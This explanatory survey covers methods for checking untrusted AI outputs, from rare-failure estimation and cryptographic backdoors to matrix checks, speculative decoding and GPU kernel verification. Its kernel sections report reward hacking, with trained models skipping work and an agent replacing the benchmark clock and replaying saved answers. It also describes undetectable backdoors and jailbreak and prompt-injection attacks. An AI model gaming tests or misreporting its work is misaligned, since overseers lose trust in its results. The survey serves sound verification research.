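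In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on small language models with one to four layers. They chose outputs that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They established the true rates with about 4 billion runs, then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

Some of the methods searched for inputs that produced the rare output and then corrected for the search. For example, if the search makes an input a thousand times more common than usual, each occurrence counts as only a thousandth of an occurrence. Another method recorded the network's activations on ordinary inputs, split each recording into two parts, and recombined parts from different inputs as if the two parts were independent. This turns 65,000 recordings into about 4 billion combinations.

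Both approaches beat plain sampling, and searching was usually more accurate. ARC is still more interested in the second approach, because searching can't measure a failure it can't find. Training a model to lower an estimate based on searching is also much the same as ordinary adversarial training.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests another method on the same kind of small models. The method splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps, so that six steps with a one-in-ten chance each make up a one-in-a-million event. Its estimates were often closer to the truth than those from recombining activations, which tended to be too high. But the high estimates scored better when the researchers penalized underestimates heavily, as someone would when the stakes are high. Searching often led to the most dangerous mistake, an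 estimate of zero for the rarest outputs.

These methods all generalize from a sample of the network's behavior, and ARC now wants estimates that don't rely on such generalization. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Ordinary sampling gives an estimated average of 1. Unless there is an explanation of the pattern, ARC's kind of estimate counts only those hundred outputs and treats the rest as 0. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, the estimated average is 100/2¹⁰⁰, or practically zero. This looks perverse, but it avoids assuming that the network behaves the same way on untested inputs, an assumption that a model could exploit by behaving well only in tests.

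ARC can do this well for one simple kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied wide networks with random weights. They started from the known distribution of inputs and calculated the approximate distribution of activations one layer at a time, without running the network on any input. In networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error of under 30%. The same amount of computing would have allowed only about 5,700 samples, which would almost never include an event that rare.

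They also used the method to train a small network to imitate a larger one without any examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary distillation. In principle, developers could train an approximation this way to avoid a disastrous error that never appeared in its training data.

However, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, and training creates structure that these calculations miss. The calculations also get worse in deeper networks, and the most detailed versions did worse than sampling in networks with eight hidden layers. They also need a formal description of the inputs, which nobody has for the questions people ask a chatbot.

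ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the "base case" of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder next step. ARC is offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, describes the estimation problem for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. Overall, he puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks that if the plan fails, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

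Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from such ambitious goals. It used to focus on fully understanding how networks work, but in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a shift toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that models will do more of their reasoning internally, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems.

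### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Someone who deliberately hides a failure can make it impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer and hides a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can then get the output they want by changing an input very slightly. For example, a bank's loan classifier approves any application after a tiny change to the amount requested.

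They proved two main results, which depend on standard cryptographic assumptions:

1. Any model has a backdoored version that testing can't tell from the original. A tester without the key can run both versions on any inputs they like, but has practically no chance of finding one on which the outputs differ.
2. For some simple training methods, the tester can also examine all the weights and training data and still be unable to tell whether there is a backdoor.

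The first result applies to any test that compares answers, whether the tester picks inputs at random or through a directed search. If the original model were a perfect copy of the trusted procedure, the backdoored version would pass every such test that anyone could feasibly run.

The second result shows that a classifier can have a harmful alteration for every input even though no efficient procedure can distinguish it from a classifier that has none. An efficient inspection that passes robust classifiers of this kind will therefore pass the backdoored one almost as often.

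Neither result shows that honest training produces such backdoors by accident. The second also covers only simple networks and requires the dishonest trainer to control the random numbers used in training. A customer who can verify the whole training process, including those numbers, has a defense that inspecting the finished model can't provide. Similarly, ARC wants to watch networks as they train because someone could obfuscate the finished weights.

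Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only choose the labels on training examples can't hide a backdoor this well. If ordinary training can learn the secret rule from those labels, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training to recover it. But the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and the theorem doesn't show how to get them.

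### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer could try to disable a possible backdoor by training the model a little more, but the 2022 work showed that some backdoors survive this. Adding random noise to each input can help only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a more reliable method for some tasks where the correct answers follow a known pattern. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

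In a simple case, the correct answer *f*(*x*) is a fixed multiple of *x*, in arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Then for any number *r*,

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*).

A user who wants the answer for *x* can pick *r* at random, run the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtract the second output from the first. Each input is completely random on its own, so an attacker who chose *x* can't control what the model receives. This turns an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time for every *x*. Taking the majority answer from three such attempts lowers that to about 0.1%.

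Goldwasser and colleagues proved related results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. A user can test everything these results assume about the suspect model, and doesn't need to see its weights. In these more general cases, the repaired model is accurate on average but can still be wrong on particular inputs. Its answers are essentially the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

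The method is useful only where people know enough about the pattern of correct answers, and nobody has found a suitable pattern in chess positions or human approval. A learned model that replaces a numerical simulation is a better candidate, if engineers know that the simulation's results are close to a polynomial.

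## When is an answer cheaper to check than to compute?

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. If someone sends two large numbers and says they are the factors of RSA-2048, anyone can multiply them and see whether the product is RSA-2048. The check works no matter how the sender found the numbers, how often the sender makes mistakes, or whether the sender is hostile.

A checker is a trusted test that accepts or rejects a single answer and takes less computation than producing one. It is sound if it almost never accepts a wrong answer, no matter what produced it. Soundness is a worst-case guarantee, so users can rely on it without knowing anything about the approximation's errors. The approximation can still waste time or fail to give a usable answer.

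### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying matrices is most of the work of running a neural network. With the standard method, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices *A* and *B* takes 1,000³ multiplications, or a billion. Suppose an untrusted source says that the product is *C*. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for this in 1977:

1. Make a vector *r* of 1,000 random zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
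3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept *C* if the two final vectors are equal.

Each product of a matrix and a vector takes a million multiplications, so the whole test takes three million. A correct *C* always passes.

A wrong *C* fails a round at least half the time. Suppose *C* has a wrong entry in column 7. In that entry's row, the two final vectors differ by a sum that includes the error multiplied by the seventh entry of *r*. With the other entries of *r* fixed, changing the seventh from 0 to 1 changes the sum, so at most one of the two values can make it zero and hide the error. The chance that a wrong *C* passes 20 rounds, each with a new *r*, is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to compute the product.

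A user could instead spend the same 60 million multiplications recomputing 60,000 of the million entries in *C*. If only one entry were wrong, this would find it 6% of the time. Freivalds' test does much better because every number it compares depends on a whole row of *C*.

The user must choose *r* after the source has committed to *C*, because a source that had *r* in advance could send a wrong matrix that gives the right result for that vector.

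*Maverick* (2026), which uses the test on language models, points out that the test saves no work when the task is to multiply a matrix by a single vector, because checking the answer takes as much work as computing it. If the matrix stays the same, as a model's weights do, the user can still save work by multiplying the matrix by a secret *r* once and reusing the result.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes two other practical limits. The error bound assumes exact arithmetic, while neural networks usually round their numbers, so a user has to tolerate small differences. The user also needs access to the matrices, which a company may want to keep secret.

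Even when the test works perfectly, it shows only that the arithmetic is correct. A collision-avoidance network could pass the test on every multiplication and still advise a turn toward the other aircraft.

### Checking and correcting programs

Freivalds' test checks only the answer. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) describes a more general approach, in which the checker can also run the program on other inputs. The checker accepts the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly reports a bug if the answer is wrong.

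Their approach works for graph isomorphism, for example. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. If a program reports that two graphs are isomorphic, it can prove this by supplying the relabeling. But if its answer is that they are not, the user would have to rule out every relabeling, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for graphs with only 20 points.

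Instead, the checker secretly picks one of the two graphs, *G* or *H*, shuffles its labels, and has the program test whether the result is isomorphic to *G*. If the graphs are different, a correct program will answer yes for a shuffled *G* and no for a shuffled *H*. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one it came from, so the program has a 50% chance of giving an answer that doesn't match the checker's choice. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million. A grant summary on Grantome describes the outcome as either measurable evidence that the answer is right or proof that the program has a bug.

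For some problems, users can also correct a faulty program without finding its bugs. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) developed the method in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues later adapted it to remove backdoors. If a program *P* is meant to compute a linear function, the user picks a random *r* and uses *P*(*x* + *r*) − *P*(*r*) instead of *P*(*x*).

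If *P* is wrong on 5% of inputs, each such difference is wrong at most 10% of the time, whatever *x* is. Taking the majority answer over several values of *r* makes errors much rarer.

| Trials | Calls to the program | Chance that the majority is wrong (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 6 | 2.8% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.03% |
| 21 | 42 | 0.00014% |

With 21 trials, the majority is wrong at most about one time in 740,000 for any *x*. The trials take 42 calls to the approximation, so they save time only if it is more than 42 times as fast as the trusted procedure.

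The user also needs to know that the error rate is no more than 5%. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to test this without trusted answers, using the example of a program that computes the remainder after division by a fixed number. One test checks that the program's answers for two random inputs add up to its answer for their sum. A program that always answered 0 would pass, so another test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the answer, which wraps around to 0 at the fixed number.

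For multiplication in this kind of arithmetic, the tests take about 53,500 calls to reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to one in a million. They fail any program that is wrong on more than 1 in 16 inputs and pass any that is wrong on fewer than 1 in 864. Programs with error rates in between may pass or fail. The user only has to run the tests once for each program.

All of this assumes that the program answers each question independently of earlier ones. A program that stored its inputs could pair *x* + *r* with *r* and compute *x*. One remedy is to send the two questions to separate copies of the program that can't communicate.

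Engineers can use the same method against deliberate interference. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (Erata, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to cryptographic devices, in which attackers can cause errors by disturbing the voltage.

Until recently, experts had to find a suitable formula for each function by hand. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, automated the search and found formulas for 64 of 80 functions. One of these was the sigmoid function σ, which is common in neural networks and had no known formula of this kind:

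σ(*x*) = σ(*x* + *r*)(σ(*r*) − 1) / (2σ(*x* + *r*)σ(*r*) − σ(*x* + *r*) − σ(*r*)).

The 80 functions were standard ones from mathematics and machine learning, such as logarithms and trigonometric functions. Better search may extend the method to more similar functions, but it can't help where the correct answers have no such pattern.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a large language model checks a small model's guesses, and the method needs no pattern in the answers. A language model normally writes one token (a word or part of a word) per run. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) had a small model propose several tokens, which the large model evaluated together in a single run.

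Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the small model gives to token *x*, and *p*(*x*) the probability that the large model gives to it. The system accepts a proposed token with probability

min(1, *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)).

If it rejects a token, it discards the rest of the proposal and draws a replacement in proportion to *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*), counting only tokens for which this is positive. The replacements make up exactly what the small model's proposals lack, as in this example with three possible words:

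| Word | Small model | Large model | Proposed and accepted | Added as a replacement | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| No | 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Maybe | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The final probabilities match the large model's for any small model, even one designed to cause harm, though a bad small model makes the system slower.

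If the large model accepts each token with probability α, independently, and the small model proposes γ at a time, each run of the large model produces on average

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. With α = 0.8 and γ = 5, that is about 3.7 tokens per run. If the large model rejects everything, each run still produces one token, as it would without the small model.

The check takes more arithmetic than ordinary writing, about 63% more in this example even without counting the small model's arithmetic. It can still save time because a large model's speed is often limited by how fast the hardware can read its weights from memory, and the check reads them only once for all the proposed tokens. Leviathan and colleagues measured a two- to threefold speedup on an 11-billion-parameter model.

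An attacker can take away the speedup. Jones (2026), in *Speedbumps*, added text to prompts that made the two models disagree more often, and in some cases the system became slower than the large model alone.

The guarantee also depends on following the acceptance rule exactly. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a widely used shortcut draws replacements from the large model's ordinary probabilities. In the example above, this would raise the probability of "yes" from 30% to 39%, because it would not fully correct the small model's preference for "yes".

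Other systems accept tokens that the exact rule would reject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested six such methods on two pairs of open models and measured how much of the large model's advantage over the small one each method kept. For the pair of Qwen models, the methods kept an average of 93% of that advantage on school math problems, but only 78% on resisting jailbreaks and 70% on resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads.

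One proposed explanation is that the first few tokens often decide whether a model refuses or complies. Being stricter about early tokens reduced successful attacks by up to 92.4% and kept 99.8% of the speedup. Most of the damage did not show up in the math scores.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can take years to find, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write the proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program checks every step. Unlike Freivalds' test, this check involves no randomness.

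The largest demonstration of the method so far came in 2026, when AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. People could accept that the formal statements were true without trusting the models or understanding how they found the proofs.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a proof assistant checks a proof exactly, but the theorem it proves may not match the original informal claim. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does.

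A programmer who asks a language model for a faster version of a reference program can also ask for a machine-checkable proof that the two programs give the same output on every allowed input. Once checked, the proof would provide a worst-case guarantee, and the programmer would have to read only the theorem statement, not the new code. This is possible because the reference program defines the right answer precisely, whereas there is no comparable definition of what a thoughtful person would approve of.

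### Claims about a whole model

The checks so far apply to one answer or program at a time, but a company selling a model may make a claim about the model's overall accuracy. Suppose it says the model is right 95% of the time, and a customer wants to know whether this figure is too high by a percentage point or more. Working alone, the customer would need trusted answers for roughly 10,000 inputs.

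The company can do most of this work without being trusted. The customer picks 10,000 random inputs, and the company reports whether the model was right on each one. The customer then rechecks a random sample of these reports. If the reports overstate the model's accuracy on these inputs by one percentage point, at least 1% of them must be false, so 300 rechecks have a 95% chance of finding a false one.

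*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) proves that this saving is about as large as possible. To detect an exaggeration of size *g*, the customer needs about 1/*g* rechecks and usually about 1/*g*² fresh inputs. The customer also has to collect the inputs after the company finishes training, because otherwise the company could prepare the model for those inputs.

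In 2021, Goldwasser and colleagues introduced the general idea of interactive proofs for learning, in which a user with little data questions a powerful but untrusted trainer. In one example, the user asks the trainer to label many inputs and hides among them some that the user already has labels for.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a certificate for trainers who don't want to answer questions from every customer. The trainer publishes it once, and anyone can check it against their own data. It covers training methods that make a series of *k* statistical queries to the data, with each query depending on earlier answers. The amount of data needed for training grows roughly with √*k*, while the amount needed for checking grows with log *k*. If *k* is a million, √*k* is 1,000 and log *k* is about 14.

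The certificate saves data but not computing time, because the user still has to carry out the steps of the training method. It also doesn't show that the model is safe on every input. These methods check averages over some distribution of inputs, so a model with a well-hidden backdoor could pass.

Self-proving models, which Amit and colleagues introduced, avoid this problem by proving each answer separately. For example, a model might output 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The proof can be that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

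As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc explain, a fixed, hand-specified checker examines each proof and must be sound against any source. The model's ability to convince the checker is only an average-case property. When the model fails to convince it, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

Sometimes a customer only wants to know whether an answer came from the right model. This matters if regulators have approved one model and the company might secretly run another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full cryptographic proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the original computation. One system needs about 15 minutes per proof for a language model with up to 13 billion parameters.

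In a faster proposed check, the company commits to every number the network computed, and the customer checks a few random paths from output back to input. Producing the evidence takes milliseconds, and the check detected substantially different models in experiments. However, its soundness against a company that forges the numbers rests on a conjecture, though attempts to forge them in some natural ways all failed.

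### Choosing between two models with one true answer

A user can learn much more from two untrusted sources that compete. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) consider a user who wants the better of two models. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the true answer requires an expensive experiment. Two powerful helpers, called provers, assist the user. At least one is honest, but the user doesn't know which.

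When every answer is either right or wrong, the user will, with high probability, choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. The user can make ε as small as they like, but the communication needed grows with 1/ε². The user needs to find out only one true answer.

Suppose the better model is wrong on one input in a billion. With ε = 0.1, the user gets a model that is wrong on at most 1.1 inputs in a billion. With a single prover, the user would need the true answers to almost every possible input to do as well.

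The protocol works roughly as follows.

1. The user ignores inputs on which the models agree, because there they are either both right or both wrong.
2. With the provers' help, the user draws a random sample of inputs on which the models disagree. The size of the sample grows with 1/ε².
3. Both provers state the true answers for this sample. If they contradict each other, the user finds out the true answer to one disputed input, and from then on believes the prover who was right about it.
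4. The user picks the model with fewer errors on the sample.

Drawing the sample of disagreements is the hard part. The models may disagree so rarely that the user would never find an example without help, and a dishonest prover might offer only examples that favor one model.

The user can prevent this by making the provers count the disagreements. One prover reports the total and the number in each half of the possible inputs. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the other prover identifies one that is. They then split that half in the same way. With a billion possible inputs, 30 splits lead to a single input, which the user can test by running both models. Once the user can rely on the counts, they can select one disagreement at random and use the counts to check whether the provers supplied the right one.

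The protocol can account for some errors being worse than others if the size of an error behaves like a distance. The factor then rises from 1 + ε to 3 + ε, so the chosen model's average loss could be about three times the better model's.

The user's work is modest, but the provers may have to examine every possible input to count the disagreements. There are about a billion possible inputs if each is 30 bits long, and about 10³⁰ if each is 100 bits long. A chess position or a question to a chatbot usually takes more than 100 bits.

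Canetti and colleagues proved that any general protocol requires this much computation if provers can only run the models. Suppose there are two models, each of which answers "yes" on a different secret input and "no" on all the others, and one of them is perfect. The provers can't tell which model is better until they find one of the secret inputs. Letting provers read the models' code doesn't solve the problem, because a general protocol could then be used to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Computer scientists believe 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

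The provers' work can be much smaller in special cases, such as when each model's answer depends on only a few known input bits. It also shrinks if the user accepts a small additional error. With ε = 0.1 and an allowance of one percentage point, the provers need to run the models on only about 10,000 random inputs, ignoring constant factors. But in a high-stakes setting, the most important errors may occur on fewer than 1% of inputs.

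The protocol also depends on one prover being honest, or on the two having opposite interests. If the provers were copies of one model with the same unknown bias, they might agree on a false answer, and the user would have nothing to check. Even if the protocol works, the user learns only which model is better, and both could be bad.

### Judgements without a cheap checker

In chess, some claims are much easier to check than others. Suppose each side always has about 30 legal moves, and a program says it can force checkmate in three. If it supplies its reply to every defense, a checker has to follow only 30², or 900, lines of play. Finding the mate by trying every move could mean following 30⁵, or about 24 million, lines. Nobody knows a similarly short proof that a quiet opening move is the best one available. To check whether the chess network picked the move that Stockfish prefers, a user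 generally has to run Stockfish.

The same is true of human approval. If a reward model predicts that a thoughtful person would approve of an answer, the obvious way to check is to ask the person, which is the slow procedure the reward model was meant to replace.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc suggest breaking such a review into small checks that a person can do. In their example, the organizer of a conference checks its schedule against randomly chosen requirements about speakers and rooms. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule violates one, each check has only a 2% chance of finding the violation. Freivalds' test would find a single wrong entry in a matrix product with a million entries at least half the time, but for most human judgements, nobody knows how to make one mistake show up in so many of the possible checks.

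Adding more checks makes it less likely that a wrong answer passes, but more likely that a right one is rejected by mistake. If a reviewer wrongly fails 1% of checks and a single failed check leads to rejection, a review of 50 checks will reject about 40% of correct schedules. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their opinions on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

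Developers can also use another AI model to check answers. Its judgments may agree well with people's on average, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point to known biases, such as favoring longer answers or the model's own writing. A source could exploit these biases, so good average agreement doesn't make the model a sound checker.

Careful people may disagree about the right answer to a question about safety or ethics. Couteau and colleagues extended their protocol to cases where the company and the customer score some outputs differently, but it works only if the exaggeration is more than twice their average disagreement. If they disagree about whether 3% of a chatbot's answers are harmless, the protocol is not guaranteed to catch an exaggeration of less than six percentage points, however many answers they score.

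## What happens when the check is weaker than it looks?

A reference program avoids this kind of disagreement, but people can still check a new program against it poorly, as they often do with GPU kernels.

GPU kernels are small programs that run on graphics processors and do most of the computing in AI systems. The trusted procedure is usually a slow, readable version written with the PyTorch library. Many developers now ask a language model to write a faster one.

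### Why passing the usual test is not equivalence

KernelBench, a widely used benchmark for this task, runs both programs on a few random inputs. The inputs all have the same shape, meaning the same number of rows and columns. A kernel passes if every number *y*′ in its output is close enough to the reference's number *y*:

|*y*′ − *y*| ≤ *a* + *r*|*y*|.

A common setting for both *a* and *r* is 0.01. The test needs some tolerance because computers round their results, and a fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order.

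The fixed allowance *a* can let wrong answers pass when the right answers are small. One KernelBench task is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 entries, so a typical right answer is about 0.0000025, four thousand times smaller than the allowance, and a kernel that outputs only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports that zeros pass 4 of the benchmark's first 60 tasks.

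Better tolerances would not fix everything. Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, studied 82 bugs in kernels from open-source libraries, most of them previously unknown. Four of these bugs show how a wrong kernel can get past a comparison of outputs:

- One kernel was wrong only when an input was exactly 0.5, a value that random inputs almost never take.
- Another added its result to a memory cell without first setting the cell to zero. Such cells often contain zero during testing, but may not in use.
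- A third produced 64 correct outputs, then wrote 4,032 more numbers past the end of its output, where the test didn't look.
- A fourth added a small constant that it should have subtracted, and the resulting error was smaller than the tolerance.

Vu and Tan judged that this kind of comparison would expose only 47 of the 82 bugs even if someone could run it on every possible input.

### How many accepted kernels are wrong

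*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models write kernels and repeatedly improve them. On 200 KernelBench tasks, its kernels ran on average 3.13 times as fast as the reference implementations. After the researchers removed the tasks with exploitable tests, the average fell to 1.49 times as fast.

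Some kernels had passed with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. A few of these can distort an average, since six false results of 50 times would add about 1.5 to an ordinary average over 200 tasks. Only the lower of the two figures is a fair guide to what the system achieved. The gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much speedup was false, because they cover different sets of tasks.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) examines how many accepted kernels were correct. The kernels came from a public collection from *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5 wrote each kernel in five rounds and received the test results after each round. Shah and Shrestha selected 2,638 of the final kernels. The collection doesn't record correctness separately, so they counted a kernel as accepted if the original system had recorded a speedup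 for it.

The auditors listed twelve properties that a correct replacement should have. The audit used ten of them because the collection lacked the information needed to test the other two.

| Property | Kernels that failed, where the test applied |
|---|---|
| Infinite and undefined values appear where the reference has them | 34.2% |
| Correct on varied inputs, including very large and very small ones | 23.6% |
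| Correct on inputs of other shapes | 18.1% |
| Keeps running totals in full precision | 13.8% |
| Adding in a different order causes only the expected rounding error | 13.7% |
| Correct in three common number formats | 11.3% |
| Treats numbers extremely close to zero as the reference does | 9.3% |
| Correct on a sum designed to expose a bad order of addition | 5.3% |
| Gives identical output on five runs | 4.9% |
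| Leaves its output on the same device as its input | 1.8% |
| Gives correct gradients, which training needs | Not tested |
| Stays within the hardware's limits | Not tested |

Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% failed at least one test, and 39.5% were broken no matter how loose the tolerance. Kernels in the second group replaced an infinite or undefined value with an ordinary number, gave different outputs on identical runs, reused memory that still held an earlier result, or failed to run.

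The 39.5% depends heavily on the first test in the table. Without that test, the figure falls to 8.7%, and the wider figure falls from 62.1% to 42.9%.

In that test, Shah and Shrestha put infinities and NaNs into the input. NaN stands for "not a number" and marks an undefined result, such as zero divided by zero. A kernel's author may never have meant it to handle such inputs, but Shah and Shrestha argue that these kernels are supposed to be exact replacements, and that a NaN is often how people notice that a training run has gone wrong. Their own kernels produced NaNs twice during development, and each time the NaNs led them to a bug. A kernel that replaced the NaNs with ordinary numbers would have hidden the bug.

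The 39.5% is therefore the relevant figure for anyone who needs an exact replacement, while the 8.7% and the 42.9% are relevant for anyone who is sure that no infinity or NaN will ever reach the kernel.

Shah and Shrestha also tested their own method:

- It rejected all 19 kernels that they had broken on purpose, and passed seven of their own kernels that they had verified separately.
- They added errors of known size to correct results, and confirmed that each tolerance lay between normal rounding and a real error.
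- Their copy of the standard KernelBench test agreed with the benchmark's own code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels.
- They traced 31 disputed kernels by hand. They found 16 clearly broken and 8 wrong by an amount that some tolerances would allow, and ruled the other 7 out of scope.

The seven good kernels are weaker evidence than they seem, because Shah and Shrestha had used six of them to set the tolerances, and the test on other shapes applied to only one. Overly strict tolerances might explain part of the 62.1%, but they can't explain the 39.5%, which involves no tolerances.

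The standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that failed the audit and rejected only 14 that passed it. A stricter version, with a tolerance of 0.0001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers, still accepted 1,263 that failed, so most of the disagreement between the test and the audit comes from properties that the standard test doesn't check.

The failure rate also varies between collections. In a second collection, which had 213 kernels, 20.2% failed after Shah and Shrestha excluded problems with number formats. Most of those kernels worked at only one shape.

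### Are these failures adversarial?

Agarwal and colleagues found two incorrect softmax kernels that had passed the KernelBench test. One split each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other filled in only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup, which they investigated because it was physically impossible.

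Nobody in that experiment had trained a model on the test, although the models' developers may have trained them on other coding tests. The chunked softmax looks like a mistake a human programmer could make. It is a benign failure that passed because the test was weak.

Training a model to pass the test produces failures that look more deliberate. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for kernels that were correct and fast. Without extra safeguards, the model learned to write a kernel and never call it, and to skip the real computation in the mode the test used. An earlier project gave no reward to code without the marker that identifies a kernel. Its model learned to include the marker, but about 10% of its programs for the simplest tasks still cheated, for example by leaving the kernel unused.

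*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six such tricks. In one, the program calls the original PyTorch operation and then passes the result through a kernel that only copies it.

An AI agent can also exploit a test while searching for faster code. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its safeguards rejected 589 of an agent's submissions, or 14.5%. Most often (6.4% of all submissions), the code calculated in a less precise format and converted the result at the end. Another 3.3% replaced the function that measures running time with one that reported a shorter time, and 1.6% saved the right answers during the correctness test and replayed them during the speed test.

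Replacing the clock is closer to a malign failure, because the agent used its skill to mislead the people measuring its work. But these results give no evidence that the agent had a goal beyond a good score.

The kernels in Shah and Shrestha's audit fall in between. GPT-5 revised its code after seeing the test results, but this process did not train the model. Most of the failures involve cases the test never covered, such as NaNs and other shapes, so they don't suggest an attempt to cheat.

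### Why the author's motive changes little

A kernel that skips most of the work is usually faster than any correct one. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 skips work this way and still passes the test. A developer who generates 3,000 candidates and keeps the fastest one that passes will then choose a wrong kernel 95% of the time. Selecting on an imperfect score usually has this effect, and a hostile author could hardly make a wrong choice more likely.

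The remedies are also much the same. The kernel has to run where it can't change the clock or read the reference's answers, and the test inputs have to be unpredictable. The test also has to measure errors relative to the size of the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues propose this relative measure, along with checks that the kernel fills in its whole output and that softmax rows add up to 1. Any one of these three checks would have caught both of their wrong kernels.

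A hostile author could still add a backdoor. A search for speed is unlikely to produce one, because checking for the trigger makes the kernel slower. Random tests therefore give more protection against errors from such a search than against deliberate sabotage. But rare failures also arise by accident, as in the kernel that failed at exactly 0.5, so anyone who needs the right answer on every input needs a sound checker whether the kernel came from a search or a hostile author.

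The reason a kernel is bad matters more once someone has caught it. Fixing the kernel may be enough if the model made an honest mistake, but if the model replaced the clock, developers also have reason to recheck the model's other work.

Some developers use language models as checkers. Lange and colleagues had models screen kernels before running them, and the models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. Screening saves computing time by removing many bad kernels early, but it is far from a guarantee that the rest are correct.

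### Comparing the programs as formulas

A program called Volta checks kernels without using test inputs. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, describe how it works:

1. Volta replaces each number in the input with a symbol, such as *x*₁ or *x*₂.
2. It runs both programs on the symbols, so that each output becomes a formula. This is called symbolic execution.
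3. It checks whether the two formulas for each output are equal for all values of the symbols.

For example, the reference for softmax on two numbers gives this formula for the first output:

e^(*x*₁) / (e^(*x*₁) + e^(*x*₂)).

Fast versions usually subtract the larger input, *M*, from both:

e^(*x*₁ − *M*) / (e^(*x*₁ − *M*) + e^(*x*₂ − *M*)).

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^*M* gives the first, so the two programs are equivalent.

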